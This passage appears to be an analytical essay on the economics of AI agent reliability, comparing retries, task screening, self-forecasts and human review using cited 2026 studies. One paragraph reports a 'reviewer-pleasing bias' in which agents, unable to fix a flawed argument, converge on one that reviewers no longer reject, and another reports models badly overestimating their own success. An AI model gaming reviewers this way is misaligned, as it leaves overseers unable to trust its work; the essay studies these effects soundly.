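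Choosing the second model to suit the task adds little. Shi and Assunção also had data from repeated runs of two older Llama models on 522 tasks. They attributed 53 percent of the variation in outcomes to the task, 42 percent to run-to-run randomness and only 4.6 percent to the match between model and task. The weaker model was reliably better on about 15 of the 522 tasks. Choosing a model for each task based on past runs improved success on new runs by 0.09 points.

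Some systems try to save time by watching a run and restarting it when it seems to be going wrong. Shi and Assunção found that such predictors mostly detect hard tasks and weak models rather than bad runs, so they raise alarms where a restart is least likely to help. In an earlier system they cite, restarting after an alarm added only 0.2 points.

Lower cost can be a better reason to switch models than greater skill. In Brown and colleagues' tests, five attempts by the cheap DeepSeek model solved 29.6 percent of the 300 software repairs for $10.80 in total. One attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model at the time, solved 26.7 percent for $51. The comparison relies on automatic tests to pick out the successful attempt. If a person had to spend 15 minutes checking each result, reviewing up to five attempts per task would cost far more than the $40 saved.

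## The value of choosing tasks in advance

Screening means deciding before a run whether a task goes to the agent or to a person. If the company could identify the 30 tasks that the mixed agent always fails, people would do them by hand from the start, saving the 7.5 hours otherwise spent checking the agent's wrong results. Screening helps only when the agent is more likely to succeed on some tasks than on others, unlike retries, which help when its failures are random.

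### The most a screener can gain

A screener has the same information about every run of a task: the instructions, the agent and any past results. So it gives them all the same forecast, even though some may succeed and others fail. The most accurate forecast is the task's success probability p, so the best possible screener ranks tasks by p.

If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, forecasting the overall success rate μ for every task gives an average squared error of μ(1 − μ), the total variance. Forecasting each task's own success probability p gives E[p(1 − p)], the variance within tasks. Knowing p for every task therefore reduces the error by Var(p), and the proportion by which the error falls is the intraclass correlation. It is 0 for the random agent, 1 for the split agent and two thirds for the mixed agent.

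The table shows each agent's success rates on the tasks a perfect screener would give it. The last column is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the usual score for such forecasts. It is the chance that a randomly chosen successful run had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

| Agent | Best third of tasks | Best half | Best two thirds | AUROC |
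|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Split | 100% | 100% | 75% | 1.00 |
| Mixed | 100% | 83% | 75% | 0.94 |

A perfect screener could also pick 50 of the 90 two-hour tasks for the mixed agent to complete with an 80 percent success rate. Without screening, the company would have to cut task length to 12 minutes to get that rate. If p follows the beta distribution that matched METR's results, GPT-5 would succeed about 89 percent of the time on the half of its tasks near two hours that it is most likely to complete.

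*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) measured this ceiling on 80,036 coding runs by three Llama models. It scored each run by how often the same model had failed the same task in its other runs, and the AUROC over the whole dataset was 0.945. Among runs of the same task, a forecast based on the task's failure rate scores 0.5, because every run gets the same forecast.

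A monitor that watches a run in progress could in principle predict failure better than a screener that uses only the task, but the early part of a run provides little useful information. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 147,002 runs by coding agents. After 20,000 tokens, 88 percent of the active runs in their largest dataset had already run tests, but none of their predictors could tell successful from failed runs of the same task better than chance. Early monitors tested by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues scored 0.50 to 0.55, while in their simulations stopping runs early was only worthwhile at scores of about 0.84 to 0.93. Failures were also harder to spot in stronger models. A screener that uses only the task therefore does almost as well as one that also watches the first steps.

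### Differences that are hard to see beforehand

The ceiling assumes that someone knows p. Tasks can differ greatly in p with no visible sign, as when a scoring program rejects every correct answer.

In the data that Srinivasan and colleagues studied, a task's results in some runs predicted its results in other runs much better than its description did. The intraclass correlation was between 0.71 and 0.82 for all four combinations of model and scaffold, so most of the variation lay between tasks. In the largest dataset, the success rate in half of a task's runs predicted the other half with an AUROC of 0.97. A model trained on simple features of the problem description, such as its length and whether it included error messages, scored only 0.56 to 0.57 on repositories it had not seen. A numerical representation of the text reached 0.62.

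Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues got similar results, 0.60 and 0.62, from the problem description and repository name. The two studies share one dataset, so this is only partly independent confirmation. If an agent succeeds half the time and a yes-or-no screener passes half of the tasks, the agent's success rate on the passed tasks equals the screener's AUROC. An AUROC of 0.60 would raise the company's success rate from 50 to 60 percent on the tasks it gives the agent.

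Reading a task more carefully helps predict its difficulty. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, had a language model grade coding tasks on 15 features, such as how much specialist knowledge they need and how easy a solution is to verify. They then used other agents' results to learn which features go with difficulty. On held-out tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the AUROC was 0.79 from the problem description and about 0.84 with the repository, the tests and the correct solution added. They estimated the ceiling at 0.945.

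These figures overstate how well the method would screen tasks in practice, because a company doesn't have the correct solution before it assigns a task. The data also mix strong and weak agents, and using each agent's average success rate as the forecast for every task scores 0.72. That forecast would score 0.5 for a company with one agent, so part of the 0.79 comes from knowing which agents are strong.

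### Task length

METR's results show a strong link between the time people need for a task and an agent's success, so length is the obvious criterion for screening tasks. But Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely changes with length between 2 and 30 minutes, so choosing five-minute tasks over 25-minute ones would gain very little. Where difficulty varies without following length, either it is hard to predict or nobody has found the right predictor.

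Task length may not predict a model's success outside METR's suite. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate. Price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer needs. METR's January note mentions the result but has no explanation for it.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test on ordinary work, in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They had 41 language models attempt more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government database of occupations, and collected over 60,000 ratings from people with experience of the work. An answer counted as a success if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits, and the models succeeded 60 percent of the time.

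Success fell only slightly as tasks got longer. Making a task ten times longer lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, or about 6.6 percentage points from the average of 60 percent. In METR's original data, Mertens and colleagues found a drop of 1.08 for the same increase in length. Raising the success rate from 60 to 80 percent requires increasing the log-odds by 0.98, which would mean choosing tasks about eight times shorter in METR's data but about 4,000 times shorter among these ordinary tasks.

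The slope varied by job family and was indistinguishable from zero in half of the 22 families. It was only 0.29 for computer and mathematical jobs, so the gap with METR's slope isn't simply due to METR's focus on software. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks hardly changed its slope, and errors in the workers' estimates of task length would have to be implausibly large to explain the gap.

The two kinds of task also differ in other ways. The models in this study answered in at most 700 words. The prompt contained all the necessary information, and there were no files to open or software to operate. METR's agents work through many steps that a program can check. Ratings also depend partly on the rater, which pulls success rates towards the middle and flattens the curve.

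The flat curve shows only that a task's length is a poor guide to its difficulty. Some tasks may still be harder than others. Five different models attempted each task, so the data can't show how consistently any one model fails it.

### Results on similar tasks

An agent's record on a task is the best available predictor of whether it will succeed at that task, but most tasks are new. Its record on tasks of the same kind is a usable substitute if the categories match the reasons the agent fails. In the refund example, the categories would have to separate credit card refunds from gift card refunds.

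Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested task categories on LiveClawBench, where 17 models attempted 134 tasks in ten domains. The benchmark's makers had sorted the tasks into three difficulty levels, which had failure rates of 31, 71 and 96 percent. Difficulty level and domain together predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with only 0.57 for the identity of the model. Someone who knows the work can apparently judge difficulty much better than the simple text analysis did, though writing a benchmark task gives its author an unusually good view of what makes it hard.

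The company needs a fair number of results before it can rule out a category of tasks. If checking two-hour work takes 15 minutes, giving a task to the agent is worthwhile when the chance of success is above one in eight, the same threshold as for a retry. The company would need to see 23 failures in a row on different tasks from a category to be 95 percent confident that the category's average success rate is below one in eight.

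Another agent's record can help identify which tasks an agent is likely to solve. Two open models each attempted the same 500 software repairs ten times, and the correlation between their success rates on individual tasks was 0.86. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues ranked the tasks for one model by the other's success rate divided by the number of tokens a run takes. In a simulation based on the recorded runs, with a budget of two million tokens, the model solved about 167 tasks using this ranking, 53 when it took the tasks in order, and 173 using a ranking based on its own true success rates. Some of the gain came from choosing tasks that take few tokens, and the token counts came from the full set of runs, which a company would not have in advance.

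### The agent's own forecast

Asking the agent whether it will succeed takes little compute. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* with three models on 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Before each attempt, a separate copy of the model estimated the probability of success. It could read the task and search the code, but could not run or change anything.

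| Model | Actual success rate | Average forecast | AUROC | Squared error of forecasts | Squared error if always forecasting the actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

All three models were badly overconfident, and a fixed forecast equal to each model's success rate would have been more accurate than the model's own forecasts. A company can correct overconfidence by comparing past forecasts with results. If tasks forecast at 70 percent succeed 35 percent of the time, it can treat a forecast of 70 percent as 35 percent. The same adjustment can't fix a poor ranking of tasks. The ranking scores are also imprecise because there were only 100 tasks. The 95 percent interval for Claude's score is 0.49 to 0.78, so its forecasts could be useless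 or quite good at ranking tasks.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the same pattern on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. Newer and larger models were not generally better at ranking them, with the partial exception of the Claude family, which improved with each generation. Newer models have since replaced those used in both studies.

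Barkan and colleagues also tested whether experience helps. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, chosen so that it could do about half. Each contract paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept about half, and its profits rose, but it became no better at telling which contracts it could do. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. The models' decisions were consistent with their forecasts of success, which were too high.

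An agent's forecast of its own success mostly reflects how difficult the task is. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), small untrained agents did simulated household chores and stated their confidence as they went. Their confidence over the first three steps separated the tasks they would complete from those they would fail with an AUROC of about 0.83. Between runs of the same task, their confidence at the first step had an AUROC of 0.53 in one test and 0.40 in the other.

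### Agreement between trial runs

A company could also run the agent several times on each task and trust it only where the results agree. For a task with success probability p, the chance that r runs include both a success and a failure is

1 − p^r − (1 − p)^r

With three runs, this is 0.75 for a task the agent has an even chance of completing and zero for a task it always completes or always fails. Suppose nobody can tell which results are right, and the failed runs of a task all produce the same wrong result. The mixed agent's results would then look like this.

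| Tasks | All three results agree | Results differ |
|---|---|---|
| 30 always completed | 30 | 0 |
| 30 with an even chance | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| 30 always failed | 30 | 0 |

Results agree on 67.5 tasks and are right on 33.75 of them, or 50 percent. The company has used three times as much computing and dropped a quarter of the tasks without improving the success rate. The outcome consistency score that Rabanser and colleagues use has the same limitation.

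Choosing tasks by whether repeated runs agree works better when the agent is usually right. If an agent always completed 60 of 90 tasks, always failed 10 and had an even chance on the other 20, keeping only the tasks on which three runs had the same result would raise its success rate from 78 to 83 percent. The method also works better if failed runs go wrong in different ways, because the disagreement then exposes tasks the agent can't do. GPT-5's repeated misreadings of software bugs suggest that failed runs often go wrong in the same way.

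Three trial runs also miss many unreliable tasks. If an agent has a 0.9 probability of success on each run, three runs include a failure only 27 percent of the time, and ten runs do so 65 percent of the time. Checking the results shows which runs succeeded, which is much more informative than whether they agree. For a one-off task, though, a single checked success means the work is already done. Checked trial runs are therefore most useful for choosing jobs that recur, such as a nightly report.

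### What a screener's mistakes cost

Suppose the company has an imperfect screener for the mixed agent. It sends the agent 80 percent of the tasks that the agent always completes, half of the uncertain ones and 20 percent of the ones it always fails. That makes 24 + 15 + 6 = 45 tasks, of which the agent completes 24 + 7.5 = 31.5, or 70 percent.

If the agent tried all 90 tasks, it would succeed on 45 and fail on 45. The screener sends it 31.5 of the possible successes, a hit rate of 70 percent, and 13.5 of the possible failures, a false alarm rate of 30 percent. The screener's AUROC is 0.70, which is better than the simple text analyses and worse than the difficulty levels in LiveClawBench.

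With a 15-minute check, a false alarm wastes 15 minutes, while a miss wastes an hour and 45 minutes because a person spends two hours on a task that needed only a check. Since a miss wastes seven times as much time, the company should withhold only tasks the agent is very unlikely to complete, and this screener withholds far too many.

The table gives the total hours of human work for all 90 tasks, assuming that a check finds every failure and a person then does each failed task from scratch.

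| Time to check a result | People do everything | Agent tries everything | Imperfect screener | Perfect screener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 180 | 112.5 | 128 | 105 |
| 1 hour | 180 | 180 | 162 | 150 |
| 1.5 hours | 180 | 225 | 184.5 | 165 |

When checking takes 15 minutes, the company does better with no screener than with this one, and even a perfect screener would save only 7.5 hours. When checking takes 90 minutes, using this screener is slightly worse than not using the agent.

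The tasks that the screener withholds have a 30 percent chance of success, so trying them would save an average of 0.3 × 120 = 36 minutes each, before subtracting the time spent checking the result. The tasks that it sends to the agent have a 70 percent chance and save 84 minutes. The screener is therefore worth using only if a check takes between 36 and 84 minutes. In OpenAI's GDPval tests, reviewing took 27 percent as long as doing the task, which would be 32 minutes here. At that rate, the company should let the mixed agent try every task unless it can find a better screener.

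The tradeoff reverses when nobody checks the results. Suppose each wrong result takes ten hours to fix later. Giving a task to the agent then saves two hours but risks ten, so it saves time on average only if p is above 0.8. The screener sends 45 tasks to the agent, of which 13.5 fail on average, and people do the other 45. The total is 45 × 2 + 13.5 × 10 = 225 hours, compared with 180 if people do everything. A perfect screener would send only the 30 tasks the agent is certain to complete, reducing the total to 120 hours.

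Suppose the company made its screener stricter, so that it sent the agent 60 percent of the certain tasks, 20 percent of the uncertain ones and 5 percent of the impossible ones. The agent would succeed on 82 percent of the tasks it received, but the total would be 174 hours, barely less than doing everything by hand. When errors take a lot of time to deal with, a screener has to be very accurate to save much time.

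### Keeping a screener current

A screener reflects how an agent performed when its past results were collected. In the earlier example, improvements to the mixed agent, from corrected scorers to better planning, raised its success rate to 94 percent. If the company kept its old screener, people would still be doing 45 tasks by hand, though the agent would now complete at least 40 of them on average if given them. Nobody would notice, because the company sees when the agent fails an assigned task but has no results for the tasks it withholds.

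Some changes affect only the cut-off for choosing tasks. Mertens and colleagues found that newer models improved by about the same amount at every task length, with success on 1.5-hour tasks rising from 60 percent to above 70 percent between mid-2024 and the third quarter of 2025. A screener based on length and calibrated on older models would still rank tasks in the right order, but it would underestimate newer models' success rates.

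Other changes alter the ranking. Srinivasan and colleagues compared the same model in two scaffolds on 7,102 tasks and found a correlation of 0.67 between its success rates on individual tasks. The true correlation is probably higher, because each task had only about two runs per scaffold and chance differences lower the measured value. Still, a new scaffold can make some earlier results misleading.

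A screener also does worse on a different mix of tasks from the one it was trained on. Ge and colleagues' predictors had an AUROC of 0.76 on SWE-Bench Pro tasks when trained on other tasks from that benchmark, and between 0.67 and 0.70 when trained only on other benchmarks. Their method can't make forecasts for a model or scaffold that is missing from the data.

The remedy is to give the agent a few randomly chosen tasks that the screener would withhold. Suppose the agent used to succeed on 30 percent of such tasks, and the company tests five of them a month and reviews the screener whenever the agent succeeds on at least four. If the success rate is still 30 percent, the company will review the screener unnecessarily in 3 percent of months. If the rate has jumped to 90 percent, there is a 92 percent chance of a review in the first month. If it has risen only to 50 percent, the chance of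 a review in a given month is 19 percent, so smaller changes take longer to detect or need more tests.

These tests save time overall when each takes 15 minutes to check. Five of them take 75 minutes to check and save three hours of work on average, even at the old success rate. They become a burden when checks are slow or when the agent could do damage during the test.

A company can also reuse what it knows about its tasks after it changes models. Ge and colleagues borrowed a method from computerised exams, which choose each question based on the answers so far. The most informative task is the one where the agent's estimated chance of success is closest to 50%. They tested this on 30 combinations of model and scaffold left out of the training data, although each model and each scaffold appeared there separately. Before any testing, their estimate of a new combination's overall ability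 was as accurate as one based on about ten randomly chosen tasks. After about 40 tasks, the starting estimate no longer mattered much. The method estimates a new agent's general ability, but it won't reveal that a kind of task has become easier for the agent than the old difficulty ratings suggest.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested Thompson sampling, which combines choosing tasks with testing them. For each task, it keeps a range of plausible values for p and draws one at random. It then picks the task with the highest draw relative to its cost. A task with few past runs has a wide range, so it sometimes gets a high draw and the agent tries it. Each failure then makes another try less likely.

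On the 500 software repairs, where the other model's record was a good guide, this method solved 162 tasks with two million tokens. That was about five fewer than following the fixed ranking did, because of the testing. A second dataset more closely resembles the company's situation after a major upgrade, since the available record came from older Llama models in a different scaffold, while the agent ran on Qwen3-Coder. There, the agent solved 46 tasks when starting from the old record and 52.5 when starting with no record.

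## The value of human review

Retrying failed tasks and choosing tasks in advance both depend on somebody finding out which results are wrong. At the company, a person does this by spending 15 minutes on each two-hour task. The reliability gap suggests an argument that people will go on doing so for a long time:

1. Agents are highly reliable only on short tasks.
2. Many buyers need highly reliable work.
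3. So people must check what agents produce on longer tasks.

### Where the argument depends on the kind of failure

The claim that agents are reliable only on short tasks comes from curves like METR's. For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of two hours and a tenfold gap between its 50 and 80 percent horizons, the curve gives a 98 percent horizon of about 11 seconds. If failures are random, the curve applies to every task, and no two-hour job is safe to hand over unchecked. The split agent has the same curve but always succeeds on half of the two-hour tasks and a fifth of the 20-hour tasks. It is highly reliable on many long tasks, but the company doesn't know which ones.

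Buyers need the same thing whether an agent fails at random or always fails on certain tasks. The difference matters most for the conclusion that people must check the agent's work. When a check catches a random failure, the agent can try again, and nobody ever has to do the task by hand. If the agent always fails on that task, a person has to do it.

When failures are random, rerunning the agent can remove the need for a reviewer. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p = 0.8 on every task and gives short answers that a program can compare. The majority answer from nine runs is right 98 percent of the time, even if all the wrong runs agree with each other. An agent that always succeeds on 80 percent of tasks and always fails on the rest stays at 80 percent however many times it runs.

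Even if the reliability gap stays constant, the need to review a particular task may not last, because agents can become reliable at it as their horizons grow. With a tenfold gap, the 98 percent horizon is about 1/640 of the 50 percent horizon, so an agent would complete 98 percent of two-hour tasks once its 50 percent horizon reached about 1,300 hours. If METR's latest figure of one work week is a 50 percent horizon, that is five doublings away, or a year and a half at the current rate. With GPT-5's gap of 5.5, agents would reach 98 percent on two-hour tasks in about nine months. OpenAI's internal figures put the 50 percent horizon at only a little over two hours, and from there it would take nearly three years with a tenfold gap.

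These dates are rough, since nobody has measured the curve at 98 percent and some tasks may have obstacles that better models don't remove. But they suggest that review of any given kind of work is temporary, while review of the longest work agents can attempt may last much longer. Human hours may also fall slowly because, as METR argues, an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take longer. If each takes twice as long, people save no time.

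### The hours each policy takes

Suppose runs are free, the reviewer never makes a mistake, and a person who does a task by hand always gets it right. As in the screening example, people need 180 hours to do all 90 tasks by hand, and 112.5 hours to check every result and redo the 45 failures. The 112.5-hour total is the same for all three agents because they fail equally often.

The three agents differ once each retries its 45 failed tasks. Checking the new results takes 45 × ¼ = 11.25 hours per agent. The random agent completes half of the tasks on average, which leaves 22.5 for people. The mixed agent leaves 37.5, and the split agent leaves all 45.

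| Policy | Agent | Checks of first runs | Checks of retries | Work by hand | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | None | 0 | 0 | 180 | 180 |
| Check everything, redo failures | Any | 22.5 | 0 | 90 | 112.5 |
| The same with one retry | Random | 22.5 | 11.25 | 45 | 78.75 |
| The same with one retry | Mixed | 22.5 | 11.25 | 75 | 108.75 |
| The same with one retry | Split | 22.5 | 11.25 | 90 | 123.75 |
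| Impossible tasks to people, one retry on the rest | Mixed | 15 | 3.75 | 75 | 93.75 |

In the bottom row, people do the 30 tasks that the mixed agent never solves, which takes 60 hours. The agent tries the other 60, and checking its work takes 15 hours. It fails 15 of them, and checking the retries takes 3.75 hours. People then do the remaining 7.5 tasks in 15 hours. They spend 75 hours doing tasks by hand, the same as without screening, so the entire 15-hour saving comes from not checking two failed attempts at each of the 30 tasks the agent can't solve.

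If the company knew every task's success probability, it could do better still by rerunning uncertain tasks until they succeeded, skipping the check on tasks the agent always completes, and giving people the tasks it can never complete. The random agent would then need 45 hours of human work, all of it checking. The mixed agent would need 75 hours, 15 for checking and 60 for doing tasks by hand. The split agent would need 90 hours, all for doing tasks by hand.

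If agents' failures are random, people become reviewers of the agents' work, but if the failures come from differences between tasks, people keep doing the tasks that agents can't.

### How many results to sample

Under task heterogeneity, a check on one result also provides information about similar tasks. If a kind of task fails with probability f, the chance that n checked results are all right is (1 − f)^n. The number of checks that gives a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

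n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f), rounded up

The right-hand column below applies when one task in ten is of the failing kind and the company samples from its whole queue without sorting it first.

| How often the kind fails | Checks, sampling within the kind | Checks, sampling the whole queue |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 29 |
| One time in five | 14 | 149 |
| One time in fifty | 149 | 1,497 |

A single failure shows that something is wrong but not whether the agent always fails at that kind of task. If the true failure rate were one in five, two checks would both fail only 4 percent of the time. Distinguishing a kind of task that always fails from one that fails half the time takes five failures in a row, and the difference matters because retries help only with the second.

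Suppose the company's 90 tasks fall into nine kinds of ten. The mixed agent always completes three of the kinds, always fails three and has an even chance on the other three, but the company doesn't know this. It checks results as they come in, allows one retry on each failure, and stops using the agent for a kind if the first four results are all wrong, in which case people do all ten tasks. The three kinds the agent always completes need only checking, which takes 7.5 hours. The three it always fails take 63 hours, and the three uncertain ones take about 28 on average, including the times when a bad start makes the company give up too soon. The total is about 98.6 hours, compared with 108.75 without the stopping rule and 93.75 if the company knew from the start which kinds the agent could do. With a dozen checks on the impossible kinds, the rule therefore saves about two thirds of the hours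 that knowing in advance would save.

Like screening by category, this works only if the kinds match the reasons for failure.

It is much harder to show that a kind of task is safe. According to the same formula, 149 correct results in a row are needed to rule out a failure rate of 2 percent or more, which is 37 hours of checking at 15 minutes each. For most decisions, the company can accept less. If a wrong result that slips through takes ten hours to fix later and a person could have redone the task in two, catching an error saves eight hours. A check is worth making when

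chance of failure × hours saved by catching it > hours to check

With these numbers, the threshold is 0.25/8, or about 3 percent. The company could stop checking a kind of task after 95 correct results in a row. If the task is rare, getting that many results could take years.

The difference between the two readings is largest for a good agent. Suppose the company upgrades to one that fails 2 percent of 1,000 two-hour tasks. If the 20 failures are random, the company must check every task to find them all, which takes 250 hours, or 12.5 hours per failure. Rerunning each failed task will then almost certainly fix it. But the company would lose only 200 hours by leaving the errors in place, so it should stop reviewing.

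If instead the tasks fall into 50 kinds with 20 tasks each, and the agent always fails one kind, reviewers can find the problem in 12.5 hours by checking one task of each kind. People then spend 40 hours doing the 20 tasks of that kind by hand, for a total of 52.5 hours. Random failures take longer to find than consistent ones but less time to fix.

### When reviewers miss errors

The calculation changes once reviewers miss some wrong results. The next table adds ten hours for every wrong result that gets through. It assumes that each check of a wrong result has the same chance of catching it and that reviewers never reject correct work.

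| Policy | Catch every error | Catch 95% | Catch 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything, redo failures, any agent | 112.5 | 130.5 | 184.5 |
| One retry, random agent | 78.75 | 107 | 186 |
| One retry, mixed agent | 108.75 | 141 | 229.5 |
| One retry, split agent | 123.75 | 158 | 251 |
| Impossible tasks to people, one retry on the rest, mixed agent | 93.75 | 103 | 130 |

With a perfect reviewer, one retry saves the mixed agent 3.75 hours. If the reviewer misses one error in 20, the retry instead adds about 11 hours, because each new wrong result is another error the reviewer might miss. If the reviewer catches only 80 percent of errors, even the random agent no longer gains from a retry, and a company that gives the agent all 90 tasks would do better to do them by hand, which takes 180 hours. Screening saves more time as reviewers get worse, from 15 hours with a perfect reviewer to nearly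 100 with one who misses a fifth of the errors.

I have found no basis for choosing among these columns.

 

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that companies' data don't yet show how often AI errors escape human review. They propose that companies look back at past work to measure how well their oversight performed, and expect this to take more effort than any of their other proposed oversight measures.

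### Errors that look right

The table assumes that reviewers miss errors at random. In that case, if a reviewer catches 80 percent of errors, the company needs two checks instead of one to find a kind of task that always fails, and 18 instead of 14 to find a kind that fails one time in five. But reviewers, like agents, may miss the same errors every time. If a reviewer overlooks a certain kind of error in every result, they won't find it however many results they check, and the company could follow the formula for n and still be wrongly reassured.

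Consistent agent errors may be especially easy to miss. A reviewer who hadn't worked out the right fix for the data-conversion bug in Mehta's study could easily think the warning Claude added was sensible, and seeing it in all five runs would make it more convincing. Random errors, such as a file saved in the wrong place, may be easier to notice because other runs of the task have different results.

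On the other hand, once someone has caught a consistent error, reviewers know what to look for and can write an automatic test for it. A random error may never appear in the same form again.

Reviewers are more likely to miss errors in polished work. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that reviewers of academic papers used to treat clear prose as a sign of clear thought, and a long, thorough description as a sign of a thorough method. This did little harm when good writing took effort. Now that language models produce it on demand, neither length nor polish separates good papers from bad, and Kostakos wants reviewers to mostly ignore the writing. Reviewers face the same problem with a tidy code change that comes with a confident explanation.

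Feedback from reviewers could make errors harder to catch. According to Machine Herald (2026), a news site that publishes AI-written articles, Google DeepMind's paper on its AI system for mathematicians describes a "reviewer-pleasing bias". When the agents can't repair a flawed argument, repeated review can lead them to one that is still flawed but that the reviewing agents no longer reject. People also find such arguments hard to analyse. This affects tasks that the agent can't do, since on other tasks a later attempt may be correct. Retrying with feedback helped computer-use agents in the earlier experiments, but that feedback came from a model with information about the scoring requirements, which a human reviewer often lacks.

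### Review time as the limit

When runs are free, reviewers' time limits how much work gets done, so a faster agent wouldn't increase the number of tasks finished. Without an agent, a person at the company does four two-hour tasks in an eight-hour day. If they instead check the agent's results and redo its failures themselves, without ever rerunning it, they finish 6.4. If they know each task's success probability, they finish 16 with the random agent, 9.6 with the mixed agent and 8 with the split agent.

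Quicker checks would help mostly if failures are random. Cutting the check from 15 minutes to 7.5 would double the random agent's figure to 32 tasks a day and raise the mixed agent's to 10.7. The split agent's would stay at 8, since all the human time in that case goes into doing tasks.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double, and so did the total review work if each one still took as long to review. The share of changes that the firm later reverted did not rise, which is mildly reassuring. But a change is reverted only after somebody notices a problem, so this measure misses errors that looked right to the reviewer and haven't caused trouble yet.

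Automatic checks can do some of a reviewer's work. Drawing on that year's survey of software teams by Google's DORA research programme, Google Cloud (2025) reports that making more changes leads to instability unless teams have strong automated testing, mature version control and fast feedback. When tasks differ, such tests are a natural way to reuse what a reviewer has learned, because one test can catch the same error in every later result.

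Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves. Automation can widen this gap by producing more experiments, code and decisions to review per hour while leaving fewer researchers to review them. It can also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and researchers freed from routine work could spend the time on review. The researchers who remain may gradually lose the hands-on knowledge they need to spot errors. That risk seems greater if failures are random, since people would then review all day and rarely do the work. With the split agent, they would still do the hardest half of the tasks themselves, though they might lose their knowledge of the easier half.

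### Work that needs 98 percent

If the agent succeeds with probability p, the reviewer catches a share d of wrong results, and a person redoes every failure correctly, the share of wrong results at the end is

(1 − p)(1 − d)

For 98 percent of the results to be right after review, no more than 2 percent can be errors that the reviewer missed. If an agent succeeds half the time, the reviewer has to catch 96 percent of its errors. At 80 percent success, the reviewer has to catch 90 percent, and at 95 percent success, 60 percent.

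The tasks in METR's 98 percent example are both critical and hard to verify, so d, the share of errors a reviewer catches, is low. If a reviewer catches half of the errors, the agent must be right 96 percent of the time to reach 98 percent overall. Review therefore helps least on the tasks where buyers need it most, and the argument for keeping human reviewers permanently becomes an argument for people to keep doing such work themselves.

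Differences between tasks offer a partial solution, because the agent may already be right 98 percent of the time on some kinds of critical task. But showing this for one kind takes 149 correct results in a row, and the company needs a reliable check to count them. It could check a sample unusually carefully, for example by having a second person do the same tasks from scratch. For two-hour tasks, that would take about 300 hours per kind of task.

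If failures are random, the company can also compare several runs of the same task, though this doesn't catch consistent errors.

### Checkpoints inside long tasks

A reviewer could check the work halfway through as well as at the end. Suppose the random agent's failures occur at a constant rate, as in Ord's half-life model. The agent then completes each hour of a two-hour task without failing with probability √0.5, or about 0.71. Checking only the end takes 15 minutes per run, and the agent needs two runs on average, so review takes an average of 30 minutes per finished task.

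If the reviewer splits the review into two 7.5-minute checks, one after each hour of work, and the agent reruns only the part that failed, each part needs 1/0.71 = 1.41 attempts on average. The total review time is then 2 × 1.41 × 7.5, or about 21 minutes. With four checkpoints, it is about 18 minutes.

This saving depends on errors showing up by the next checkpoint. If they become visible only in the finished result, the reviewer finds nothing at the halfway check and still has to spend 15 minutes reviewing the whole result at the end. Each run then takes 22.5 minutes of review, and the average per finished task rises from 30 minutes to 45.

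The evidence is mixed on how early errors become visible. Programs that monitored coding runs detected no useful early warning signs, and the drift in tool use that Lee measured appeared only in the second half of a run. But a person might notice more. For example, a misread instruction may be visible in the agent's plan before it starts work. A person who knew the software might also have caught some of GPT-5's mistakes by reading the notes that Mehta had it write before editing.

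For tasks that the agent always fails, a checkpoint can instead be used to locate the step the agent can't do. If each of the mixed agent's 30 impossible tasks had one such step that took a person half an hour, and people did only that step, they would spend 15 hours, plus the time to find the step and hand the work back, instead of 60. Not all long tasks can be divided like this, and METR deliberately picks ones that can't.

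### How much people steer agents today

Companies' own figures show that people still intervene in a large share of agents' work, especially on longer tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI reported on its researchers' use of coding agents between January and July. Success rates generally rose at every task length, but over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Fewer than half of these successes would therefore count in a test like METR's, where nobody helps the agent. An automatic classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out sessions with uncertain outcomes.

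The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, agents completed 46 percent of delegated tasks without human help. The figure therefore covers work that researchers chose to give an agent, and the success rate across all their work could be lower.

Google also still relies on human involvement. The news site Decrypt reported in October 2026 that about 88 percent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the production code. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that some components of AI research and development are becoming automated "but humans remain involved", and that the whole process is not accelerating significantly.

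Review covers more of the code than steering does. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that human developers review the AI-generated code. So the roughly 12 percent of changes that needed no steering may still have taken up a reviewer's time.

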